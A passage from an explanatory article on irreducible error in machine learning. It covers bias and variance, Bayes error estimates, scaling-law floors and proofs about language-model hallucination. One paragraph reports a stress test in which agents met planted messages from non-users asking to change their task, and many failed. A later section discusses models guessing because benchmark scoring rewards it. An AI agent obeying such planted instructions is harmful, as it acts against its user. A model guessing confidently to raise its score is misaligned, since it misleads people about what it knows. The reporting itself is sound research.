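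The finding about reasoning length, which Hägele and colleagues call their most robust, holds up better. Accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, so the effect that Graham and colleagues describe should push the ratio down, but the ratio rises. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this happens because a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one can. The trend would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. Even so, someone who knows only that a model reasoned for a long time could predict from the trend that its errors are more likely to vary. Extending the trend to future systems is harder to justify without knowing its cause.

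The study also assumes that the irreducible error is zero, so any mistake in the answer key counts as the model's bias. Suppose the key is wrong for 2 of 100 questions, and a model picks the truly correct answer 99% of the time. Nearly all of the model's real error is variance, but the two wrong entries lower variance's measured share to about one third. Wrong entries affect this share most on easy questions, where models make few other errors. They might therefore explain part of the share's rise from easy questions to hard ones.

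Ambiguous questions have the opposite effect, because a model that reads a question in two reasonable ways will give varying answers. Graham and colleagues tried to avoid ambiguity by using 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had a clear desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another language model group the answers into incompatible positions. For the 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them much newer than those in the original study, the answers to each question fell into an average of about 1.06 positions. Models with narrow extra training, for instance on insecure code, often contradicted themselves. The test detects only glaring contradictions, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer passes it.

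Newer models also make many errors that repeat. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave agents ordinary computer tasks, such as changing a password, and planted four hazards in the environment, including a message from someone other than the user asking for a change to the task. The average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Thirteen of the models made four attempts at each task, and 12 of these did worse in the best of four attempts with the hazards than in a single attempt without them. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 44% with four attempts and the hazards, and 93% with one attempt and no hazards. If most of the new failures had been occasional lapses, four attempts should have recovered far more of the tasks. Lia and Dipta did not compute a ratio of variance to error, and they chose hazards that pull an agent in a particular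 direction, though deployed agents meet such situations too.

The mix of repeating and varying errors also differs between models. *Latent Coherence* (2026) compares the probabilities that seven language models state directly with those implied by their other answers. GLM's discrepancies scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging would remove most of them. DeepSeek had the second-lowest noise, but 44% of the variance in its discrepancies was persistent.

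The evidence therefore supports the claim that, on tasks with a well-defined correct answer, the 2025 models' errors contained more variance when the models reasoned for longer. It does not establish the broader claim about advanced systems in general. Hägele and colleagues themselves warn that bias would come to dominate as models improve if the training objective is misspecified.

### Which errors averaging removes

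If E independent answers each have a variance of V, their sum has a variance of EV. Dividing the sum by E divides the variance by E², so the average has a variance of V/E and an expected squared error of

noise + bias² + V/E

When the squared bias is 0.1, the variance is 0.3 and there is no noise, a single answer has an expected error of 0.4. Averaging ten answers reduces it to 0.13, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.103. Most of the reduction comes from the first ten answers, and no number of answers brings the error below 0.1.

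Hägele and colleagues tested this on GPQA with 320 answers per question from o4-mini, averaging the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, as expected, and the bias stayed the same.

Which errors count as variance depends on whether we repeat only the answer or the training as well. Suppose models trained on the faulty hospital scale's readings predict 50 grams too much on average. Each training run shifts a model's typical prediction by a random amount with a standard deviation of 30 grams, and each answer adds another random error with a standard deviation of 40 grams. Leaving aside chance differences between babies, the expected squared error is 50² + 30² + 40² = 2,500 + 900 + 1,600 = 5,000. Averaging many answers from one model removes the 1,600 but not the 900, because the shift from training is the same in all of that model's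 answers. Averaging many separately trained models would remove the 900 as well, but not the 2,500 from the scale.

Averaging over training runs can remove even approximation error. The mean of many models that output 20 or 21 degrees is close to 20.5, which none of them could output alone. Each model's own output is the same every time, so averaging repeated outputs from one model would not change it.

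For questions with a single right answer, the usual way to combine several answers is to take the most common one. If there are two options and a model is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent answers is right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Voting makes a model give its usual answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is correct.

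Agents often cannot average over repeated attempts. As Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, a program that has already deleted a file or sent a payment cannot go back and try again. It can still compare several plans before acting, but this helps only if the randomness affects the plan and not just its execution.

Once averaging has removed the variance, the remaining squared error is the noise plus the squared bias. Separating the two requires an independent estimate of the noise, which more answers from the same model cannot provide. A steady error of 0.1 might come from a wrong average prediction that better training could correct, or from outcomes that no predictor could foresee.

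## How the irreducible part is estimated

An independent estimate of the noise is easy to get in a simulation, because whoever wrote the simulation chose the probability of every outcome. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real task, so researchers estimate the noise from how often similar cases have different outcomes, how often people label the same case differently, or where the loss seems to level off as models get larger.

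### Neighbours with different labels

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, studied a classifier that gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. Suppose there are two classes, and let r be the probability of the less likely class for a given case. This r is also the Bayes error for that case. With unlimited training data, the nearest example is so similar that the same r applies to it, but its label is drawn independently. The classifier is wrong when the two labels differ, which happens with probability 2r(1 − r).

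This is at least r, since r never exceeds one half. Averaged over all inputs, it is at most 2R(b)(1 − R(b)), because the average of r² is never smaller than the square of the average r. If Q is the classifier's long-run error, then

R(b) ≤ Q ≤ 2R(b)(1 − R(b))

A long-run nearest-neighbour error of 10% therefore only narrows the Bayes error to between 5.3% and 10%. It is 5.3% if every input is equally uncertain, and 10% if four fifths of the inputs have a certain outcome and each of the rest is equally likely to have either outcome.

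With finite data, the nearest example may be quite unlike the new case, and the measured error may be far from its long-run value. In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) tested how many examples such estimates need, using simulated data for which they knew the true Bayes error. They ran 2,500 simulations for each of four arrangements of two classes, from simple clusters to nested spheres. Estimates based on nearest neighbours were clearly more accurate than the alternatives tested. Even so, keeping 95% of the estimation errors within a range of five percentage points required at least 1,000 examples per class, and 2,500 with only four features. Some alternatives overtook nearest neighbours as the number of features grew, but they also missed the five-point target.

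A range of five percentage points is too wide to distinguish an irreducible error of 1% from one of 5%. Four features are also very few, since even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers.

### Several labels for the same input

In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2023) avoid the need for similar cases by using several labels for each input. If a share η of all possible annotators would choose the first of two classes, the Bayes error for that input is the smaller of η and 1 − η. Averaging these errors over the inputs gives an estimate of the task's Bayes error. With exact shares for 10,000 inputs, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of falling within 0.7 percentage points of the true value, however many features the inputs have. The calculation doesn't use the inputs, so it also works when they are confidential,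 as medical records often are.

In practice, only a few annotators label each input, which makes the estimate too low on average. Suppose 80% of people would call a papaya tasty, so its Bayes error is 20%. With one taster, the estimate (the share of tasters in the minority) is always zero. With three tasters it averages 16%, and with five it averages 18.6%. The shortfall comes from samples in which most tasters hold the less common view, so the more common view is counted as the minority.

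In *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove that with m labels per input, this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m for clear-cut inputs, but may shrink only in proportion to 1/√m for inputs close to an even split. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with about 50 labels per image, the earlier upper bound on the bias was 0.557, which is useless because the Bayes error for two classes cannot exceed 0.5. The new bound is 0.00276.

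But the estimated floor for these images was higher than the test error of a Vision Transformer, an image classifier that misclassified 0.05% of them. No classifier can have a long-run error below the true floor. Having too few annotators could not explain the discrepancy, because that would make the estimate too low.

Ushio and colleagues trace the problem with the estimate to how people labelled the images. The creators of CIFAR-10 found pictures by searching the internet for each class name, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels and had people remove the mislabelled ones. The labels therefore largely reflect what the full-sized pictures showed. The annotators whose disagreement was used in the estimate saw only the shrunken versions, which are harder to recognise. Their disagreement measured how uncertain people are about tiny pictures, but a model may find patterns in the pixels that people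 miss.

The proposed correction, isotonic calibration, fits a curve that maps the share of annotators who chose a class to the actual frequency of that class, according to the labels that define the task. The curve can never fall as the share rises. For example, suppose 60% of annotators say "animal" for every picture of an animal and 40% say it for every picture of a vehicle. The uncorrected estimate of the irreducible error is 40%. The fitted curve maps 60% to 100% and 40% to 0%, so the corrected estimate is zero.

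With enough data, the calibrated estimate approaches the true floor if the annotators' shares rank the inputs correctly by their true probabilities. Calibration alone is not enough. If half of the pictures show animals, assigning every picture a probability of one half is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated floor is 50% even if the classes are easy to tell apart. In general, the estimate describes a predictor that uses only the annotators' shares, and the picture may contain more information than those shares.

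A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two annotators agree. If there are two possible labels and each annotator independently picks the more common one 80% of the time, two annotators agree on only 68% of the inputs. A model that always gives the more common label matches a randomly chosen annotator 80% of the time. If r is the probability that an annotator picks the less common label for an input, two independent annotators disagree on it with probability 2r(1 − r), the same formula as for nearest neighbours. Cover and Hart's inequality therefore also applies to annotator disagreement, without requiring unlimited training data. If two annotators disagree on 10% of a large set of inputs, the lowest achievable error rate for predicting one annotator's label is between about 5.3% and 10%.

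### Emotion labels and the choice of estimator

Many tasks with more than two classes have only about three labels per input. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how little we can learn about irreducible error from so few labels. Its main data came from GoEmotions, about 58,000 online comments with an average of 3.41 annotators each. Inoshita grouped the 27 emotions and "neutral" into seven classes and asked how much of a standard classifier's 38.8% error was irreducible when the target was the label of a randomly chosen annotator.

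Inoshita split each comment's annotators into two groups to avoid using the same labels twice, estimating the floor from one group and scoring the classifier against the other. A comment with three annotators then has two labels for the floor and one for the score. If the two labels for the floor are both "joy", every reader might choose "joy", or only 80% might. Two labels can't distinguish these cases, so an estimator has to make up for the missing annotators with an assumption.

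The simplest estimator treats the observed label shares as the true probabilities, which makes the estimated floor too low. Other estimators correct for this. One uses the whole collection to estimate how often people disagree and which emotions they confuse, and then treats even comments with unanimous labels as somewhat ambiguous. Inoshita also tried removing the part of the disagreement that a separate model attributed to careless labelling.

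| Estimate of the floor | Share of the classifier's error that counts as irreducible |
|---|---|
| Observed shares, minus estimated carelessness | 38% |
| Observed shares | about 52% |
| Corrected for the small number of annotators | 90% to 103% |

Better models could remove most of the error according to the first estimate, but almost none according to the last. The true floor cannot exceed 100% of the error, so Inoshita treats a share above that as a warning that the floor was overestimated or that test labels leaked into training, rather than as evidence of superhuman performance. The only claim that held under every setting was that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible.

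That figure is deliberately cautious. When the target is a random annotator's label, careless labels, like the clerk's random flips, add to the irreducible error. The lowest estimate excludes this added error from the irreducible part but still counts it in the classifier's measured error, which lowers the irreducible share. Someone predicting the label a careful reader would choose should exclude it from both.

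Inoshita also compared five classifiers with the same corrected floor. Three of them, the standard networks and a larger one, had errors close to the estimated floor, and the larger network's error was almost the same as that of the best standard network. This is weak evidence that they had reached the floor, because models trained on the same comments may share errors that better training could remove. The only large language model in the comparison was GPT-4o-mini, which had an error of 52.6%, so the results provide little evidence about newer models.

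The same problem arises when the task is to decide whether each of the 28 labels applies. Using the observed shares without correction, as Ishida and colleagues' method does, gives an average floor of 2.7%. One correction raises it to 3.7% and another to 11.2%. For BRIGHTER, another collection of texts labelled for emotion, estimates of the irreducible share of a classifier's error are closer together, ranging from 42% to 54%. BRIGHTER has an average of 8.5 annotators per text, which narrows the range. The range also excludes the kind of estimate that was lowest for GoEmotions, because BRIGHTER lacks the annotator identities needed to estimate carelessness.

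### The limit of a scaling curve

Language models rarely see exactly the same context often enough for anyone to count what follows it. Researchers therefore estimate the floor for next-word prediction by training models of different sizes and extrapolating the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted

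L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the log loss on new text, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The loss is in nats per token. A nat is the unit that natural logarithms produce, and equals about 1.44 bits.

As N and D grow without limit, the last two terms vanish and leave E, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the entropy of natural text. They interpret the second term as approximation error, the shortfall of a perfectly trained model with only N parameters. The third term combines estimation and optimisation error, because training takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample.

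Their best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For these values, N^0.34 is about 4,868 and D^0.28 is about 2,517, so the loss is

1.69 + 406.4/4,868 + 410.7/2,517 = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16

or about 1.94. On this account, 87% of the loss is irreducible.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) reconstructed the data from a figure in the original paper and refitted the same formula. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They found that the original constants fitted the reconstructed data poorly, and that the published uncertainty ranges were so narrow that producing them would have required over 600,000 training runs.

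| Fit | E | Size term | Data term | Total | Share above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | 13% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 8% |

The two totals, computed from unrounded terms, differ by only 2%, but the reducible part falls by more than a third, from 0.247 to 0.157. Nearly all of that drop comes from the data term. Under the original constants, doubling the training data would lower the loss by 0.029, compared with 0.018 for doubling the number of parameters. Under the new constants, either change would lower it by about 0.017. A small difference in the estimated irreducible loss can therefore change whether a shortage of data or of parameters appears to matter more.

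### Why the limit is not a measured entropy

E is the value at which a formula levels off. It may differ from the entropy of the text because the actual loss curve levels off above the entropy, because the formula levels off at a different value than the curve does, or both.

The straight line fitted to x² is an example of the first problem, since its risk levels off above the irreducible error however much data is used. Scaling studies of language models increase N and D but usually keep the general design and the source of the training data fixed. If these choices cause an error that increasing N and D doesn't remove, E includes that error.

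The floor for natural text also depends on the context length, because additional context can lower it but never raise it. Suppose a document repeats a random ten-digit telephone number 600 characters after its first appearance. A model given only the previous 500 characters has to guess the digits again, which adds about 33 bits to its loss, whereas a model given 1,000 characters can copy them.

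As for the formula, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, show how strongly the limit depends on it. They trained 117 models on program code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens, and fitted two formulas to the same results. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave a limit of 0.2193. The other formula, called Farseer, allows the benefit of more data to depend on the size of the model. The part of its loss that remains with unlimited data is

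exp(−0.0047 N^0.239 − 0.8188)

which tends to zero as N grows. For 3.8 billion parameters it is already about 0.18, below the limit that the first formula sets for models of any size.

Farseer fitted the 117 results slightly better, with an average error of 0.82%, compared with 1.03% for the first formula. It also better predicted the losses of three larger training runs, with errors between 0.1% and about 1%, while the first formula's predictions were all too high, by 1.7% to 3.5%. But the lowest loss in those three runs was 0.254, above both limits, so the test couldn't show directly which limit was right.

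The entropy of code is very unlikely to be zero, because a loss of zero would require predicting every token of other people's programs with certainty, including comments and variable names that the programmers could easily have written differently. This counts against Luo and colleagues' suggestion that there may be no theoretical ceiling to the gains from scaling. Farseer is the better formula for predicting the loss of the next few models, but that doesn't make its limit a good estimate of the irreducible loss.

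Leaving out E distorts the rest of the fitted curve. Suppose the true loss is 1 + 1/√x, where x is model size in some unit. Between x = 1 and x = 100, the loss falls from 2 to 1.1. A formula without a floor, c/x^a, matches both values if a is 0.13, although the true exponent is 0.5. At x = 10,000, this formula predicts a loss of about 0.6, but the true loss is 1.01 and can never fall below 1.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, find that omitting the floor can easily make exponents too small by more than a factor of two in practice. They also criticise Hoffmann and colleagues' formula because it often fits much worse than separate curves for each model size or each amount of data. Each of these curves has its own limit. For instance, with training data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants imply that the loss would level off at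 1.85 as the model grew, because the data term would remain.

Barkeshli and colleagues prove that the limit equals the entropy in one simple case. The sequence is a random walk on a network of points, where each step depends only on the current point, and the learner estimates the probability of each step by counting. The expected loss is E + B/D plus smaller terms, where E is the entropy of a step. The proof works because the learner's function class contains the true probabilities and the context includes everything relevant. Neither condition is known to hold for language models.

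### An assumed floor and the best loss so far

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, needed a floor to work out how much of a model's reducible error repeated training can reveal. They combined the predictions of similar models, such as ones that differed only in the random choices made during training. If L̄ is the average loss of the individual models and P is the loss of their combined prediction, then

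L̄ − E = (L̄ − P) + (P − E)

The first bracket on the right is the "spread", a version of variance for log loss, and calculating it requires no estimate of the floor. The second is the combined prediction's remaining reducible error. It corresponds to the bias, and calculating it requires knowing E.

For example, three training runs of a model with 9.7 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte on recent web text, and their combined prediction had a loss of 0.435. The spread between runs, adjusted for the small number of runs, is 0.016. That is 14% of the reducible error if the irreducible loss is 0.334, and 9% if it is 0.260.

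Across model families, the disagreement between models fell slowly with size, roughly as N to a power between −0.08 and −0.20. With the researchers' central estimate of the floor, the rest of the reducible error fell faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing share. If the floor were below about 0.14 nats per byte, that share would shrink as models grew in all five public families to which the researchers fitted the trend.

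Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore reported a range for the floor instead of a single value. For each candidate floor, they refitted the other constants and checked how well the curves matched the measured losses. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, and values between 0.260 and 0.352 fitted acceptably. However, two existing models, Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had already achieved losses below 0.352 on the same text. Since the floor cannot be higher than a loss already achieved, the researchers lowered the top of the range to 0.334, the lower of the two models' losses.

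The researchers used another floor for small models that read text one byte at a time, with at most 512 bytes of context. Extrapolating from public models gave a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, while the best loss measured in these conditions was 0.638, by Kimi-K2-Base. Which of the two is used as the floor matters little for a weak model. One of the researchers' own models, with 170 million parameters, had a loss of about 1.10, so its reducible error is 0.51 with the lower floor and 0.47 with the higher one. For Kimi-K2-Base, the reducible error is 0.044 with the lower floor and zero with the higher one. The floor is therefore least helpful for the strongest models, where people most want to know how much improvement is left.

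A model's own uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the average entropy of its predictions equals its average loss. But a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency is also perfectly calibrated, and its entropy is far above the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found small calibration errors in public models, but this doesn't show that those models have learned all they could from the context.

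### Why token entropy is not a rate of mistakes

An entropy of 1.69 nats per token means that, on average, the next token is about as uncertain as a choice among 5.4 equally likely options. It does not determine the share of tokens that a model gets wrong. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is one bit and the best guess fails half the time. If one token has a probability of 89% and 23 others share the remaining 11% equally, the entropy is still about one bit, but the best guess fails only 11% of the time.

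A model that fails to guess the next token often hasn't made a mistake, because a text can have many acceptable continuations, just as there can be many acceptable poems about rain. Predicting tokens well also doesn't guarantee that what a model writes is true, because the text it learned from may contain false statements.

Serious mistakes can also make very little difference to the loss. Suppose a program of 1,000 tokens works only if one comparison sign is right. Giving the correct sign a probability of 1% instead of 99% adds 4.6 nats at that token, or 0.0046 nats per token averaged over the program. The two estimates of E from Hoffmann and colleagues' data differ by 0.13, nearly 30 times as much, so measuring how often programs fail requires running them.

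### Testing a claimed floor

To be testable, an estimate of irreducible error should come with a definition of the task that includes the inputs, the loss, the population of cases and the source of the labels. For emotion labels, the definition should also specify whose labels count and whether a prediction should match one annotator or the majority. A model that sees the rest of a conversation may have a lower error than the irreducible error estimated from single comments, but this doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because the model uses more information.

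The most direct test of an estimated floor is to look for a predictor with a lower error on new data from the same task. The data should be new because a model that has already seen the answers can appear to beat the floor. A model can also appear to beat it by chance. An error of 0.05% on 10,000 images is five mistakes, and a classifier with a long-run error of 0.1% would make five or fewer about 7% of the time. Five mistakes would therefore be weak evidence against a floor of 0.1%, but strong evidence against a floor of 1%.

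Researchers can also test the estimator on simulated data that resemble the real task, with the same number of examples, features and annotators. If some real inputs have 50 labels each, they can hide all but three and check whether the estimate stays close to the estimate from all 50. For scaling curves, they can fit the formula to the smaller models and predict the loss of the larger ones, as Luo and colleagues did. Success supports the formula at those sizes, but formulas with very different limits may pass the same test. A fair report would give the range of limits from all the formulas that pass, capped at the lowest loss any model has achieved.

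These tests can show that an estimated floor is too high more easily than they can confirm that it is correct. A better predictor proves that some of the supposedly irreducible error was reducible, but years without improvement may only mean that everyone has used similar models, data and methods. For the pseudorandom functions described earlier, failed attempts would look the same as if the floor were 50%, although the true floor is zero.

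## Whether language models must state falsehoods

Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call "hallucinations". For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Several papers offer proofs that such errors are inevitable, while OpenAI maintains that they are not. Both claims can be right because they rest on different assumptions about which questions a model must answer and what counts as an error.

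### Turning a language model into a classifier

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proved a lower bound on the errors of base models, which are trained only to predict the next word. They showed that a model that generates only valid statements could also tell valid statements from false ones, so whatever makes it hard to tell them apart also causes errors in what the model generates. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

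Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain a falsehood, with sizes |V| and |E|. The training text follows a distribution p, which the proof assumes is free of errors, so p(E) = 0. The model generates text from a distribution p̂. Its error rate, err = p̂(E), is the probability that it generates a text containing a falsehood.

Now consider a test in which half of the texts come from p and the other half are random picks from E. We can use the model as a classifier by counting a text x as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and as an error otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of the test that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

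err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts above the threshold. It compares how often the model generates such texts with how often they occur in the training distribution, so it is a weak measure of miscalibration.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. Each false text above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. The other kind, valid texts below the threshold, makes up q/2 of the test if it makes up a share q of the training distribution. The model generates texts below the threshold with a probability of at least q − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model therefore generates falsehoods below the threshold with a probability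 of at least q − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the probability of falsehoods above the threshold gives the bound.

For example, suppose the training text consists of the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally common, and a model has learned 800 of them. For the other 200, it spreads probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364,000 possible false statements, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Each statement about those 200 people has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the 200 true ones. It therefore gets 10% of the test wrong. Since δ is zero, the model's error rate must be at least 20% minus 1/364, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%.

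A different model might mention only the 800 people whose birthdays it has learned. It would make no errors, which the bound allows because δ is now 0.2. But it would predict the training text terribly, because it gives no probability to a fifth of it. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the log loss as one scales the probabilities above the threshold up or down. The slope is zero at a minimum of the loss, so ordinary next-word training tends to make δ small.

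### Facts that appear only once

Developers don't have a list of the facts their training text omits, but they can estimate how common such facts are. Suppose a training set has 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the set no longer contains the fact. The next mention from the same source is therefore about 20% likely to give a birthday that the set lacks. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and colleagues call the share of mentions whose fact appears only once the singleton rate, or sr.

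They prove a bound for facts without any pattern, where each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and K is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. "I don't know" counts as a valid answer. The bound is the source of the often repeated claim that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The claim leaves out the correction terms. For a perfectly calibrated model, the formula gives at least 18% for 100 million examples, but only about 8% for a million.

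The theorem also shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses a model that memorises every answer in the training set, guesses evenly for everything else, and answers "I don't know" as often as that answer occurs in the training distribution. This model is right about every fact that appeared once, so it errs only on facts that never appeared. The example also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough, because a calibrated model copies the rate of "I don't know" in that text, and the people who wrote it may have known things that the model has had no chance to learn.

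All of this error is reducible. The best possible predictor of the training text is p, which never produces a falsehood, although its log loss is above zero because a text can continue in many ways. When a birthday is missing from the sample, the resulting error is estimation error, since the model could have stored the date if the sample had contained it. Training a larger model on the same text would not help, but a search tool that finds the date would.

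Other false statements have other causes. Almost every country's capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is near zero and, as expected, models rarely get capitals wrong. Publications also tend to appear in several places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models store such facts poorly, which would make this approximation error. Approximation error is clearer in an old kind of language model that predicts each word from only the two before it. It cannot tell whether "completely out of" follows "she lost it" or "he lost it", so if both are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. If the training text contains falsehoods, even p produces them, and the error comes from a wrong training target.

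### Scoring that rewards guessing

After next-word training, developers train models further to make them useful and truthful. This may break the calibration that the bound relies on, so the bound doesn't explain why released models still make false statements. Kalai and colleagues blame the way people score models. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might give some credit, but possibly less than it gives an answer rated fair despite containing a falsehood.

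On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, so it had higher accuracy despite making almost four times as many errors. When the question stated that only correct answers, not abstentions, would earn credit, GPT-5-mini guessed too. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

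In February 2026, the team also tested four larger models, with and without a simple check. In the check, each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
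| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

(The article gives each model's accuracy and its score after losing a point for every wrong answer. The difference between the two is the error rate, to within about a percentage point.)

The check removed between a third and about two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state in the question how many points a wrong answer or an abstention earns. With open rubrics, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried. When wrong answers carried no penalty, though, they used a different version of the check, in which the model always answered and picked the better of its two responses.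 Because the model never abstained in that case, the improvement of one or two percentage points doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowered a model's score.

Stating the rubric also changed what the models did without the check. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to make its best guess, so it had been withholding some correct answers. When the question stated a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four models still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

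These experiments show that accuracy scores can penalise a method that reduces false statements. They don't show how much of the models' guessing comes from such scores, because they didn't involve training models under different scoring rules. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5-mini both abstained often, so developers can evidently build models that give up some accuracy to avoid errors.

The rates in the table are also a poor guide to everyday use, because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president, and the models ran with default settings. Newer models have replaced all four. The rates also depend on the set-up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an error rate of 26% and an abstention rate of 52% for what appears to be the same GPT-5-mini, compared with 21% and 63% in the later test. It also mentions that some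 models get nearly every SimpleQA question right, presumably by searching the web.

### The argument from computability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any disagreement between a computable model and a computable "ground truth" function. It shows that no model can learn every computable function, and concludes that any model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate.

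The proof uses a diagonal argument, a standard method in logic. Take any training procedure that a computer can carry out, and list every model it could return, one for each possible training set, as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. Number all possible prompts too, and define the correct answer to prompt n as the shortest text that none of the first n models gives, taking the alphabetically first if there is a tie. The model h₅ is then wrong about prompt 5 and every later prompt, and every other model is likewise wrong from its own number onwards. If the models always stop, the correct answers are computable, because a program can find them by running the models. But the procedure cannot learn these answers from any amount of data.

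This ground truth depends on the training procedure, much as the worst distribution in the no-free-lunch theorem depends on the learning algorithm. A different procedure could learn it without data by always returning the program that computes it. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version, in which there is a single ground truth for which every computable model answers infinitely many prompts incorrectly. But no program can compute correct answers for that ground truth, because such a program would itself be a computable model that is always right.

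*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from the theorem that models cannot correct themselves completely and so need external aids, such as a system that retrieves documents. External aids may be a good idea, but the theorem is not a reason for them. A model combined with a retrieval program and a fixed set of documents is still a computable function, so the theorem applies to it too.

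Suzuki and colleagues object that infinitely many prompts can have a tiny total probability. Suppose half of all prompts have one character, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. There are infinitely many prompts of more than 30 characters, but together they make up less than one in a billion of the prompts that people enter. A model that is wrong about all of them and right about the rest would almost never make a mistake.

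They then prove that some training procedure can make the probability of an error as small as one likes, for any ground truth and any distribution of prompts. The procedure memorises the answers in its training set and returns an empty text for any other prompt. With enough data, it will almost certainly have seen every short prompt, and prompts beyond some length are rare. The proof assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that future prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts.

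The amount of data required is impractically large. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion possible ten-character prompts, and each further character multiplies the number by 27. Suzuki and colleagues show that no procedure can do much better without assuming something about the ground truth. Their result therefore doesn't suggest that real models will soon stop making errors, but it does show that infinitely many errors need not be frequent. The diagonal argument doesn't explain why a model gets a birthday wrong, since a short table of dates would have prevented the mistake.

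### Avoiding errors by answering less

Xu and colleagues define hallucination so that "I don't know" counts as an error unless it is the correct answer. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) instead lets a system answer yes, no or "I don't know" and counts only a wrong yes or no as an error. A system that always abstains then makes no errors. The remaining limit is on coverage, the set of questions to which a system gives a definite answer.

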